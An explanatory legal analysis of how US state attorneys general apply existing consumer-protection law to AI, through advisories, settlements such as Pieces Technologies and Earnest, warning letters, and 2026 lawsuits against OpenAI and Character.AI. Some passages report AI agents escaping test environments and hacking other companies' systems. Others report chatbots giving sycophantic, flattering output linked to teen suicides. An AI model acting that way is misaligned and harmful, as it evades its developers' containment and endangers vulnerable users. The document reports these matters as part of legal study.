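# Can State Attorneys General Regulate AI with Existing Consumer-Protection Law?

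## What power over AI does existing consumer-protection law give a state attorney general?

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, elected in most states, and can sue companies on the public's behalf. Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and most of these statutes also ban unfair ones. Lawyers call them UDAP laws, for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Legislatures passed most of them in the 1960s and 1970s. Since 2024 attorneys general have argued that these laws cover AI, and have relied on them in settlements, warning letters and lawsuits. Opponents of new AI statutes cite that record as evidence that states already have the laws they need. Consumer advocates, sponsors of AI bills and many attorneys general disagree. Much of the dispute is about what the existing laws allow an attorney general to do.

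### Deception and unfairness

UDAP laws are modeled on a federal statute. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair competition, and in 1938 it added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to section 5 of the FTC Act. Neither consumers nor states can sue under section 5, so state legislatures copied the ban into their own law and gave their attorneys general the job of enforcing it.

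Deception means a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. Under the federal test, the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that any particular customer believed the claim. A firm that advertises the wrong error rate for its transcription tool can break the law even if its own staff believed the figure.

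A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement. Under the federal test, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Courts in some states, including Massachusetts and Connecticut, still use an older and broader test, which the FTC set out in a 1964 statement on cigarette advertising and later abandoned. Under that test, a court also considers whether a practice offends established public policy and whether it is unethical or oppressive. This matters for AI because a breach of another law, such as one on discrimination, can count as evidence of unfairness in those states.

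Texas has no general ban on unfairness. Section 17.46 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* outlaws "false, misleading, or deceptive" practices and gives 34 examples, from winding back an odometer to withholding known information to induce a sale. A few of the examples, such as price gouging in a declared disaster, look more like unfairness than deception. Texas consumers can also sue over "unconscionable" conduct, which takes advantage of their lack of knowledge or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree". But the attorney general can sue over practices that the Act declares unlawful, and section 17.46 declares only deceptive practices unlawful. On that wording, a Texas case against an AI company normally needs a misleading claim or omission. The Act also excludes most claims for bodily injury, death or mental anguish.

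These differences shaped the complaints when eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Each complaint largely followed its own state's statute, according to *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

TechFreedom, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, sees the variation among state laws as a reason to use federal law instead. Its president, Berin Szóka, accepts that consumer-protection law should apply to AI as it does to any other product, but objects to inconsistent versions of it. Szóka proposes that Congress preempt, or override, state law by barring states from applying their own consumer statutes to AI services and letting attorneys general enforce the federal standard. Companies would then have one rule to follow, but states like Massachusetts would lose their broader unfairness test.

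### From first demand to penalty

An investigation usually starts with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or answers that comes before any lawsuit. In Texas, the attorney general's consumer protection division can send one to anyone it believes may hold relevant documents, including a company outside the state that has broken the Act. The division can also require sworn statements and question people under oath whenever it reasonably believes an investigation would serve the public interest, even if it does not yet suspect a violation. The recipient has at most 20 days to ask a court to narrow the demand or set it aside. Anyone who destroys or falsifies documents to evade a demand risks a fine of up to $5,000 and a year in jail. This may be the most useful power for AI, since test results and incident reports otherwise tend to stay inside the company. Apart from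 using the documents in enforcement, Texas keeps them confidential within the attorney general's office unless the company consents or a court orders otherwise.

Many investigations end in a settlement. In Texas, this takes the form of an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that a court must approve. The state used one in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company. An assurance is not an admission of a violation, but a later breach of its terms is prima facie evidence that the company broke the Act, so the company loses on that point unless it can rebut the evidence. An assurance can also require the company to return money. *Chapter 93A*, the Massachusetts UDAP law, provides for an equivalent called an "assurance of discontinuance".

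If talks fail, the attorney general can sue. Massachusetts requires five days' notice and Texas requires seven, with exceptions for urgent cases. Both statutes allow a suit against a company that is only "about to" engage in an unlawful practice, so an attorney general does not always have to wait until a customer is harmed. The state must still identify a deceptive or unfair practice to stop, and neither state's UDAP law requires a developer to submit a model for testing before release. In Texas, a company cannot end the case by stopping the practice after the state contacts it, and a consumer's signed waiver of rights is no defense.

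A court's main remedy is an injunction, which orders the company to do something or to stop doing it. Courts can also order restitution, which in Massachusetts means returning money or property to people with an "ascertainable loss". Texas courts can also compensate identifiable people for actual damages, going back no more than two years before the suit. Restitution works fairly well for a paid subscription sold on false claims, but poorly for a free chatbot, because the user may have paid nothing that a court could return.

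An attorney general can also seek civil penalties, which go to the state. Under *Section 4* of Massachusetts's Chapter 93A, a court can impose up to $5,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful, and can make it pay the state's investigation costs and legal fees. A company that breaks an injunction faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

The maximum penalty in Texas is $10,000 per violation, half of what it was before the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* of 2019. The state doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew the practice was illegal, though such knowledge is one factor in setting the amount. If the practice was calculated to take money or property from someone aged 65 or over, the court can add up to $250,000. Violating a Texas injunction also carries a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, but the total is capped at $50,000,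 a very small sum for a large AI company.

Neither penalty section defines a "violation", so the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts them. If a company misled 100,000 Texas customers, the maximum would be $1 billion if the court counted each customer as a violation, but $10,000 if it counted a single advertising campaign.

Attorneys general can also work together. *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), by the law firm Benesch, describes coalitions that share information and seek settlements with nationwide terms, which can bind a company even in states with weak laws. Benesch adds that elected attorneys general have a political incentive to act on AI before legal standards settle. This leads to quick enforcement, but companies may find it hard to predict.

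### The Massachusetts advisory

On April 16, 2024, Andrea Campbell of Massachusetts became the first attorney general in the country to publish guidance on how existing law applies to AI, according to the law firm Pierce Atwood's *Massachusetts Attorney General Clarifies Position on Artificial Intelligence*. Her office's *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection … Laws to Artificial Intelligence* addresses developers, suppliers and users of AI. Its central claim is that the "novelty, complexity and claimed inscrutability" of AI systems do not exempt them from Chapter 93A, the state's consumer-protection law. The advisory links each practice that the office considers unfair or deceptive to an existing consumer regulation in title 940 of the state's code.

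| Practice | Regulation (940 CMR) | The office's example or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False advertising of an AI system's quality, value or usability | 3.02(2) | Claiming a function that the system lacks |
| Supplying a system that is defective or impractical for its advertised purpose | 3.02(4)(d) | Suppliers must make sure that it performs as intended |
| Misrepresenting reliability, safety, condition or manner of performance | 3.05(1) | Calling a system fully automated when people do part of the work; untested claims that it is free from bias or as accurate as a human |
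| Breach of warranty | 3.01, 3.08(2) | Selling a system that works in testing but is not robust enough for real use |
| Misrepresenting audio or video of a person to obtain business or personal data | 3.05(1) | Deepfakes, cloned voices and chatbots used for fraud |
| Breaking other laws that protect public health, safety or welfare | 3.16(3) | None given in the list; the office later applies it to discrimination |

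The items on false claims apply ordinary consumer law to a new product. The items on defects and warranty go further, because they could make a company liable for selling an AI system that performs badly, whatever its advertising promised. They are also less certain. The decisions that the office cited for them date from 1990 and 1999 and have nothing to do with AI, and it is an open question how a court would judge whether a general-purpose chatbot is fit for its "ordinary purpose."

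The last row covers duties that come from other statutes but that the attorney general can enforce through consumer-protection law. Massachusetts anti-discrimination law, Chapter 151B, forbids practices that look neutral but discriminate in operation. The office applies this to algorithms that disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic, and in its view such a violation may also breach Chapter 93A. Chapter 93H requires companies to safeguard personal information and report data breaches, and expressly allows enforcement through Chapter 93A. The office also pointed to federal credit law, under which a lender that uses an AI model to help reject an applicant must still give accurate and specific reasons.

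An advisory has no legal force of its own. It creates no new offense, and a judge who reads Chapter 93A differently can ignore it. Massachusetts could go further, since Chapter 93A lets the attorney general issue binding regulations. In *American Shooting Sports Council v. Attorney General* (1999), one of the cases the office cited, the state's highest court upheld the attorney general's authority to regulate handgun safety that way. The 2024 advisory does not use that power. It may still matter in court, because Massachusetts penalties depend on what a company knew or should have known, and a company that ignored a published warning will have a harder time claiming it didn't know.

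### Oregon, California, New Jersey and Connecticut

Other states followed, and their documents rest on consumer-protection law to very different degrees.

Oregon's guidance is the most specific on selling practices. In *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company*, the Oregon Department of Justice (2024) listed AI-written product reviews, chatbots that falsely claim to be human and "flash sales" that run all year. It also wrote that a developer or a deployer (the business that uses an AI system on or for its customers) may break the law if it has reason to know that the product regularly generates false information but does not tell buyers and users. The department considers that a developer may in some circumstances be liable to consumers who never dealt with it directly.

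But the more demanding parts of the Oregon guidance come from the state's privacy act. The act requires companies to assess the risks before processing personal data in ways that pose a heightened risk to consumers, and to obtain consent before using sensitive data to train a model. These duties apply before anyone is harmed, and the UDAP law contains nothing comparable. The guidance also covers discrimination under the Oregon Equality Act.

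California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories on January 13, 2025. One covers consumer protection, civil rights, competition and privacy, and the other covers healthcare, according to Hunton's *California AG Issues Legal Advisories*.

New Jersey's guidance from the same month concerns anti-discrimination law, so it doesn't show that UDAP law covers AI. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) addresses employers, housing providers and places of public accommodation that use automated tools to make decisions about people. It imposes no new obligations on employers, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Division on Civil Rights Issues New Guidance on 'Algorithmic Discrimination'* (2025).

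Connecticut's William Tong published a memorandum on February 25, 2026 that again combines several bodies of law. Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026), the fullest account, describes sections on civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and antitrust. In the consumer-protection section, Tong warns against AI-assisted advertising that misstates price or quality. Penalties run up to $5,000 per violation, and consumers who lose money or property can also sue. The newest duty, in force since July 1, 2026, is under the privacy statute, which requires covered businesses to disclose in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. The legislature had to add that requirement in 2025. Tong concluded that the memorandum "focuses on the past and present, as it must" (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Releases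 Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The FTC and the limits of the federal model

Many state courts look to the FTC when they interpret their states' consumer-protection statutes, so changes in the FTC's position on AI also matter to the states.

The FTC's position that AI companies get no exemption from the law on deception predates the Massachusetts advisory. Its 2023 civil investigative demand to OpenAI sought advertisements and public statements about the accuracy of the company's products, and any research on how consumers understood them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a set of actions against five companies. Three of the five were deceptive business-opportunity cases, which FTC staff described as an old type of case, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

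Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating testimonials and reviews. The FTC alleged that the company had given subscribers the means to produce false reviews that would mislead other people. This theory did not depend on Rytr lying to its own customers. Rytr settled, and the final order banned it from offering any AI service that writes customer reviews.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. By December 2025 he was chair, and on December 22 he and Mark Meador, the only other sitting commissioner, set the order aside. The FTC now held that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Its consumer-protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The decision was also political, because the Trump administration's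 AI Action Plan had told the agency to review its past orders and this was the first action to do so, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

The reversal binds no state, and no court ruled on the theory. But the legislatures of Texas and Massachusetts have told their courts to take guidance from FTC interpretations, so a developer sued over what its users did will surely cite Rytr. The Massachusetts advisory is vulnerable to that argument because its item on deepfakes and voice cloning quotes a 2023 FTC blog post that extended liability to makers of a tool "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its only purpose. A state could respond that such a tool is worse than one that somebody might misuse, but that is harder to argue than it was in 2024. Cases over a company's false claims about its own AI do not face this difficulty, since the FTC promised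 to keep pursuing such claims when it announced the reversal.

In the summer of 2026, the FTC also opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On October 14, the FTC sent the two companies civil investigative demands, which a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Their contents are known only from an unnamed source cited in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), who said that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. A demand is a request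 for evidence and does not establish a violation. The interest in marketing suggests that the FTC may be considering an ordinary deception case, in which it would compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew.

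## What have attorneys general obtained from AI companies without a trial?

Attorneys general have so far obtained most of their results from AI companies by negotiating or sending letters. The results vary widely. One company only had to explain how it calculated an error rate, while another agreed to test its models every year and report the results.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a generative AI tool that summarizes patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024). The tool had produced more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays across all the company's clients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations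 of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

A hallucination is false or misleading AI output, which in a patient's record could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital could distinguish the claims only if it knew what Pieces meant by "critical" and "severe".

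Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, investigated Pieces under the state's deceptive-practices law, before Texas passed a separate AI statute. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces gave his office an interview and extensive documents on its calculations. Paxton's office concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Its announcement didn't include its own error rate, so outsiders can't tell how inaccurate it thought the figures were.

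The two sides signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, which Paxton announced on September 18, 2024. Pieces made these promises:

- If it advertises an accuracy metric, it will disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it. As an alternative, it can have an outside auditor substantiate the claim, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.
- It will not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about the accuracy, reliability or efficacy of its products, or about how it measures them.
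- It will warn current and future customers about any harmful uses of its products that it knows of or could reasonably know of.
- It will give customers documentation on the type of data or models behind each product, the intended uses, the known risks to patients and providers, and the kinds of misuse that make errors more likely.
- It will notify its directors and employees of the settlement and submit to monitoring by the state.

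The promises last five years, though Pieces can ask to be released after one. The company paid nothing. It can also keep advertising the same rate if it explains the figure and can back it up.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), it also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products". The company has a point, since the office's press release alleged false statements about "accuracy and safety", while Pieces maintains that the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates. But a duty to document risks to patients is a safety measure, whatever it is called. Pieces also objected that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries.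 Without one, it is harder for a state to prove the figure false, but hospitals also have reason to distrust a figure that comes without a definition.

A rate this low takes a very large sample to support. Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Reviewers would therefore need about 300,000 summaries to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, or about 474,000 if they found exactly one severe error. Finding none in 10,000 summaries would support a claim of only 3 in 10,000, thirty times the advertised rate. This calculation is an illustration, and Paxton's office has not described using such a method.

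The sample Pieces needed also depends on how it looked for errors. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks summaries at random, a second AI compares them with the medical record, and a physician reviews the ones it flags. If the second AI misses an error, no physician sees that summary and it counts as clean. If the second AI caught 80% of severe errors, the necessary sample would rise from 300,000 to 375,000 summaries, and Pieces would need a separate study to establish the 80%. Pieces had 5.4 million summaries, more than enough for a check of this size. Its promise to disclose the method is therefore more useful than it may seem, because a hospital that knows the sample size and the review process can do this calculation itself.

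### Earnest

Under the Massachusetts Attorney General's July 2025 *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the student lender Earnest Operations paid $2.5 million and agreed to change how it builds and checks its lending models.

Earnest used fairly simple models to give each applicant a score, which produced a recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate. People chose the variables and their weights in the first model for refinancing student loans. One variable, used until September 2017, was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. Attorney General Andrea Campbell alleged that this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card before Earnest considered their ability to repay.

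Campbell also objected to Earnest's rejection letters, which federal law requires to give specific reasons. Staff chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that left out some of the real ones, such as the applicant's school, so they sometimes picked a different one. When Earnest began generating the reasons with a model, it sometimes failed to find one, and an employee who couldn't inspect the lending model had to work out why it had rejected the applicant.

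Most of the case relied on federal credit law. Campbell alleged that Earnest had violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, and argued that these violations also breached the state's Chapter 93A, as her office's 2024 advisory had said they could. She also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group, and that failing to take such precautions was itself an unfair or deceptive practice. Her office added that consumers who saw Earnest advertise its underwriting technology could reasonably expect it to have safeguards. If a court agreed, Chapter 93A would come close to requiring companies, or at least lenders, to test their models. No court has ruled on that theory in this case because Earnest, which denied the allegations, settled.

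The settlement creates that duty for Earnest anyway. The company must test its underwriting models for discrimination every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of its models that records the training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. An internal team oversees the algorithms, and employees can report bias to it without reprisal. Earnest must also adopt methods to ensure its models are interpretable, so that it can give applicants accurate reasons. It had to drop the college default rate and a school-ranking variable from its models, end the green-card rule, and stop asking applicants for access to their social media accounts. It must send the state an initial compliance report and then annual reports for three years, and provide underlying data on Massachusetts consumers on request.

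Massachusetts obtained these duties, which apply before anyone is harmed, without a new AI statute. But lending is a favorable area for this because anti-discrimination law gives Earnest's testers something definite to look for, and loan records show who was rejected. A state seeking a similar settlement from a chatbot company would first have to decide what counts as a failed test.

### The 2025 letters

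In 2025 the states tried to get commitments from chatbot companies without first proving or formally alleging a violation. On August 25 the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent a letter from 44 attorneys general to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character.AI. The letter followed the disclosure of internal Meta documents that approved chatbots engaging in "romantic roleplay" with children as young as eight. The signatories told the companies that they had a legal obligation to children as consumers, and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They set no deadline and listed no specific measures, and the association acknowledged in its announcement that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action.

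The second letter was far more demanding. On December 9, 42 state attorneys general (2025) wrote to the same 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" output, addressing their legal representatives instead of their chief executives. Sycophantic output is output aimed at winning the user's approval, for example by flattering them or validating their doubts. The attorneys general defined delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead the user, including responses that misrepresent a chatbot as human. "Likely to mislead" is close to the legal test for deception. The attorneys general cited several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California.

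They blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to produce responses people rate highly. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a company that relies too much on thumbs-up ratings can end up with a model that flatters its users.

The attorneys general gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to the letter's 16 demands. They wanted companies, before releasing a model, to test it for harmful sycophancy, let outsiders evaluate it, and publish the safety results. They also wanted companies to separate safety decisions from revenue and tie executives' performance reviews to safety outcomes. Once a product is on sale, companies should keep a permanent warning on the chat screen, log incidents publicly, notify users who were exposed to harmful output, and recall the product if they cannot fix it. The attorneys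 general also wanted independent audits that state and federal regulators could review.

Neither letter has legal force, so ignoring the January deadline was not itself illegal. A company that ignores a civil investigative demand, by contrast, can end up in court. The attorneys general wrote only that a failure to add safeguards "may violate our respective laws". They listed duties to warn users, avoid selling defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy. None of these duties explicitly requires companies to publish test results or base executives' performance reviews on safety. The letter does point to a specific duty to assess a product's impact on children in advance, and for that it cites a Maryland statute on children's online safety.

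The demands for public commitments may matter more than they seem to, because if a company promises to test every model before release and then skips a test, a state can bring an ordinary deception case. For the same reason, a cautious company lawyer might advise saying as little as possible.

The first responses were noncommittal. OpenAI said it was "reviewing" the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns, while Microsoft declined to comment, according to California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. The attorneys general had asked for replies by email and for meetings, so some commitments may have stayed private. But five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 had signed the December letter, so evidently those signatories were not satisfied.

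Character.AI did restrict minors' access to some chatbot features. The letters are hard to credit for this, since the company also faced a wrongful-death lawsuit from 2024 and investigations by several states. The company later went bankrupt, and in October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the restrictions were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the planned sale, which included the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Earnest's assurance, by contrast, binds its successors,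 so a buyer of that company would have to continue the annual tests.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI made the most far-reaching safety commitments in October 2025, and attorneys general obtained them through their authority over charities, not through consumer-protection law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and later put its business into a for-profit subsidiary. In 2025 it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pay its investors but must also weigh a stated public purpose. Attorneys general can sue to stop a charity from giving up assets it holds for the public, so OpenAI needed Kathleen Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California not to object.

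Both attorneys general used that leverage in September 2025, when they wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots and made clear that their ongoing reviews covered safety. On October 28, Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Under the terms, the nonprofit can still appoint and remove the directors of the business. When those directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can order safeguards, including halting the release of a model.

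Six weeks later, the December letter asked all 13 companies to separate safety decisions from revenue. OpenAI had already accepted a version of this because it needed approval from two attorneys general. No charity controls Google, Meta or Microsoft, so a state has no similar approval to withhold from them. The OpenAI commitments show what a state can get when a company needs its approval, but they are not evidence that UDAP laws are enough.

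### Settlements as working rules

Lawyers who defend companies often advise clients to treat these settlements as guidance on what regulators expect. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) advises technology companies to be careful with accuracy claims and treats the Pieces settlement as a sign of stricter standards in Texas. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025) describes the Earnest settlement as "a roadmap for governance expectations around automated lending systems".

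This prediction is sensible. A lender in Massachusetts now knows what Campbell's office looks for, and testing a model is probably cheaper than an investigation. Law firms have a commercial reason to stress the risk, because they sell compliance advice, and a client alert is not evidence that any client followed it. Still, if enough lawyers give the same advice, a settlement with one company can change how others behave.

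The settlements are much weaker as law. Each binds the company that signed it and, in Earnest's case, its successors. Neither sets a precedent, since both companies denied the allegations and no judge decided whether the Pieces figure was false or whether failing to test a model is unfair. Earnest's settlement doesn't protect it from other states, because it releases only claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. The next attorney general in either state could take a different view of what the law requires. If a competitor of Pieces advertised an equally unexplained error rate, it would not be violating the settlement, so Texas would have to open a new investigation and, if the competitor refused to settle, prove its case in court.

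## Can these laws reach AI harms beyond false advertising?

Pieces Technologies advertised an error rate, which a state could check against the company's own records. In 2026 states began suing chatbot companies over harms that are much harder to tie to an advertisement, including suicides, compulsive use, bad medical advice and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. No court had found a violation in any of these suits by early December, so the states' accounts are still allegations.

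### The lawsuits

In January, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, an app on which users chat with invented personas. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by lawyers from the firm O'Melveny, describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the company presented the service as safe for minors although its age checks and content filters were ineffective or easy to bypass. In one case the state cites, a girl said about 50 times that she intended to kill herself, and nobody alerted her parents or connected her with help.

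Pennsylvania's Department of State, not its attorney general, also brought a case against Character.AI. The department alleges that chatbots practiced medicine without a license and that some personas claimed to be psychiatrists licensed in Pennsylvania, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The case rests on professional licensing, so it isn't a test of UDAP law.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Only four of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) use the state's UDAP law. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, two forms of product liability, fraud and public nuisance. Florida evidently did not want to depend on consumer-protection law alone.

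On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the attorneys general want local juries to hear the cases. The states are seeking civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Some of these suits also went beyond UDAP law. Arkansas added claims of negligence, nuisance and defective design, and Arkansas and Montana relied on privacy statutes that protect minors.

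Texas followed on October 23 with two counts, one under its UDAP law and one under a children's online safety statute (Bot Mutiny, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access*, 2026). The UDAP count repeats several items from Florida's list of unfair practices, such as offering content unsuitable for children without adequate age verification. The same outside lawyer, Ashley Keller, represents both states. But the Texas law is largely confined to deception, and a weak age check does not mislead anyone unless the company claimed or implied that it was strong. The suit's political background will also make the choice of defendant easier to attack, though it has no bearing on whether the claims are true. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton was running for the US Senate with heavy backing from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok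 competes with ChatGPT. Texas has taken no action against Musk over Grok.

The only ruling reported in the OpenAI cases by early December decided which court would hear Florida's suit. One of Florida's counts treats violations of COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, as unfair practices under state law, and OpenAI argued that the case belonged in federal court. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge held that the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a violation of federal law, and that "complete preemption" did not apply. That doctrine only determines whether a case can move to federal court, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA overrides the count. No court has yet ruled on whether Florida's claims are sound.

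### Arizona's five theories

Arizona's case is the clearest test of what a UDAP law can do by itself, because the state relied only on consumer-protection law and divided its claims into five theories.

The most conventional theory is that OpenAI made false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its App Store ratings. Arizona has to meet the ordinary test for deception but doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Timing is a weakness, though, because OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and all the states' allegations may date from before then, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Courts could still impose penalties for earlier statements, but an injunction governs future conduct, so the states need evidence about the current product.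 Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has supplied some by reporting that several of the new protections don't work as intended.

Arizona also alleges that OpenAI hid its use of "dark patterns", or manipulative design, to make users dependent. It cites the chatbot's human-like manner and its sycophancy. For this theory, the state must prove that OpenAI left out something that would have mattered to users. The human-like manner is a poor example because anyone who opens ChatGPT can see it. Sycophancy is a better one because users can easily mistake a flattering answer for a good one. Florida quotes OpenAI's 2025 admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission shows that the flaw was real, but not that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent, and the company can reply that it disclosed the problem by publishing it. Arizona would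 probably need internal documents to show what OpenAI knew earlier.

The theory about design is the furthest from false advertising. Arizona alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by designing an inherently dangerous, addictive product without adequate age verification or testing. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI made a false statement, but it does have to meet the unfairness test. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "adequate", since UDAP laws set no standard for testing a chatbot. Florida alleges that Altman pushed for the release of GPT-4o without sufficient safety review, even though OpenAI's own scientists had urged caution. If that is true, a judge could use the scientists' advice as the standard instead of inventing one.

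How a state defines the practice also affects which benefits a court weighs under the federal test. In its product-liability claim, Florida asserts that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh any benefit of having an AI chatbot available. A court is unlikely to accept that about a product that hundreds of millions of people use. But if a state challenges only the lack of a proper age check, the court has to weigh only the benefits of not having one, such as convenience and privacy.

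Arizona's fourth theory is that offering "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice is unfair. The state must show that people acted on bad advice, suffered substantial harm and could not reasonably have checked the advice first. Many users can check it. The benefits are also considerable, because some users have no affordable professional to ask. Books and websites also give medical information without a license. A state has a much easier case if a chatbot claims to hold a license, as Pennsylvania alleges against Character.AI, because that claim is false. Arizona's theory is probably the weakest of its five because it would cover chatbots that never made such a claim.

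The last theory concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Arizona alleges that OpenAI failed to secure the closed environments in which it tests agents, that agents hacked other systems as a result, and that the company hid this from consumers. OpenAI has acknowledged hacking incidents, including one discovered in July in which an agent broke into another AI company. To prove that the silence deceived ChatGPT's customers, Arizona must still show that the incidents would have mattered to someone deciding whether to use ChatGPT. A person who wants help with a recipe may not care how OpenAI contains its experimental agents. The theory is stronger if OpenAI told the public that it tested its models safely while it knew that agents were escaping, because the state could then point to a statement that the silence made misleading.

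### OpenAI's response and the likely defenses

OpenAI's public statements preview some of its arguments. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission, and that the version for teenagers has safeguards against self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. The average reveals little about the people in the complaints, who may have used it for hours. OpenAI also said that it wants to work with states on policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

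OpenAI can argue in court that many of its claims were puffery, the legal term for claims too vague to mislead. A statement that safety is "core to our mission" is hard to prove false, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" sounds like a boast. The states will have a stronger case with "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which Florida also quotes, because a parent could reasonably rely on it and a state can test the default settings.

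OpenAI can also argue that it disclosed the product's limits, since ChatGPT warns users that it can make mistakes. Florida replies that the company's advertisements contained no such warning. A better answer for the states is that a parent would not learn from a warning about mistakes that the chatbot might encourage self-harm. But the company's openness could still weaken claims that it hid risks. Texas begins its petition with a 2015 remark by Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The remark suggests that he knew of grave risks, but it is hard to accuse a company of concealing a danger that its chief executive discussed in public.

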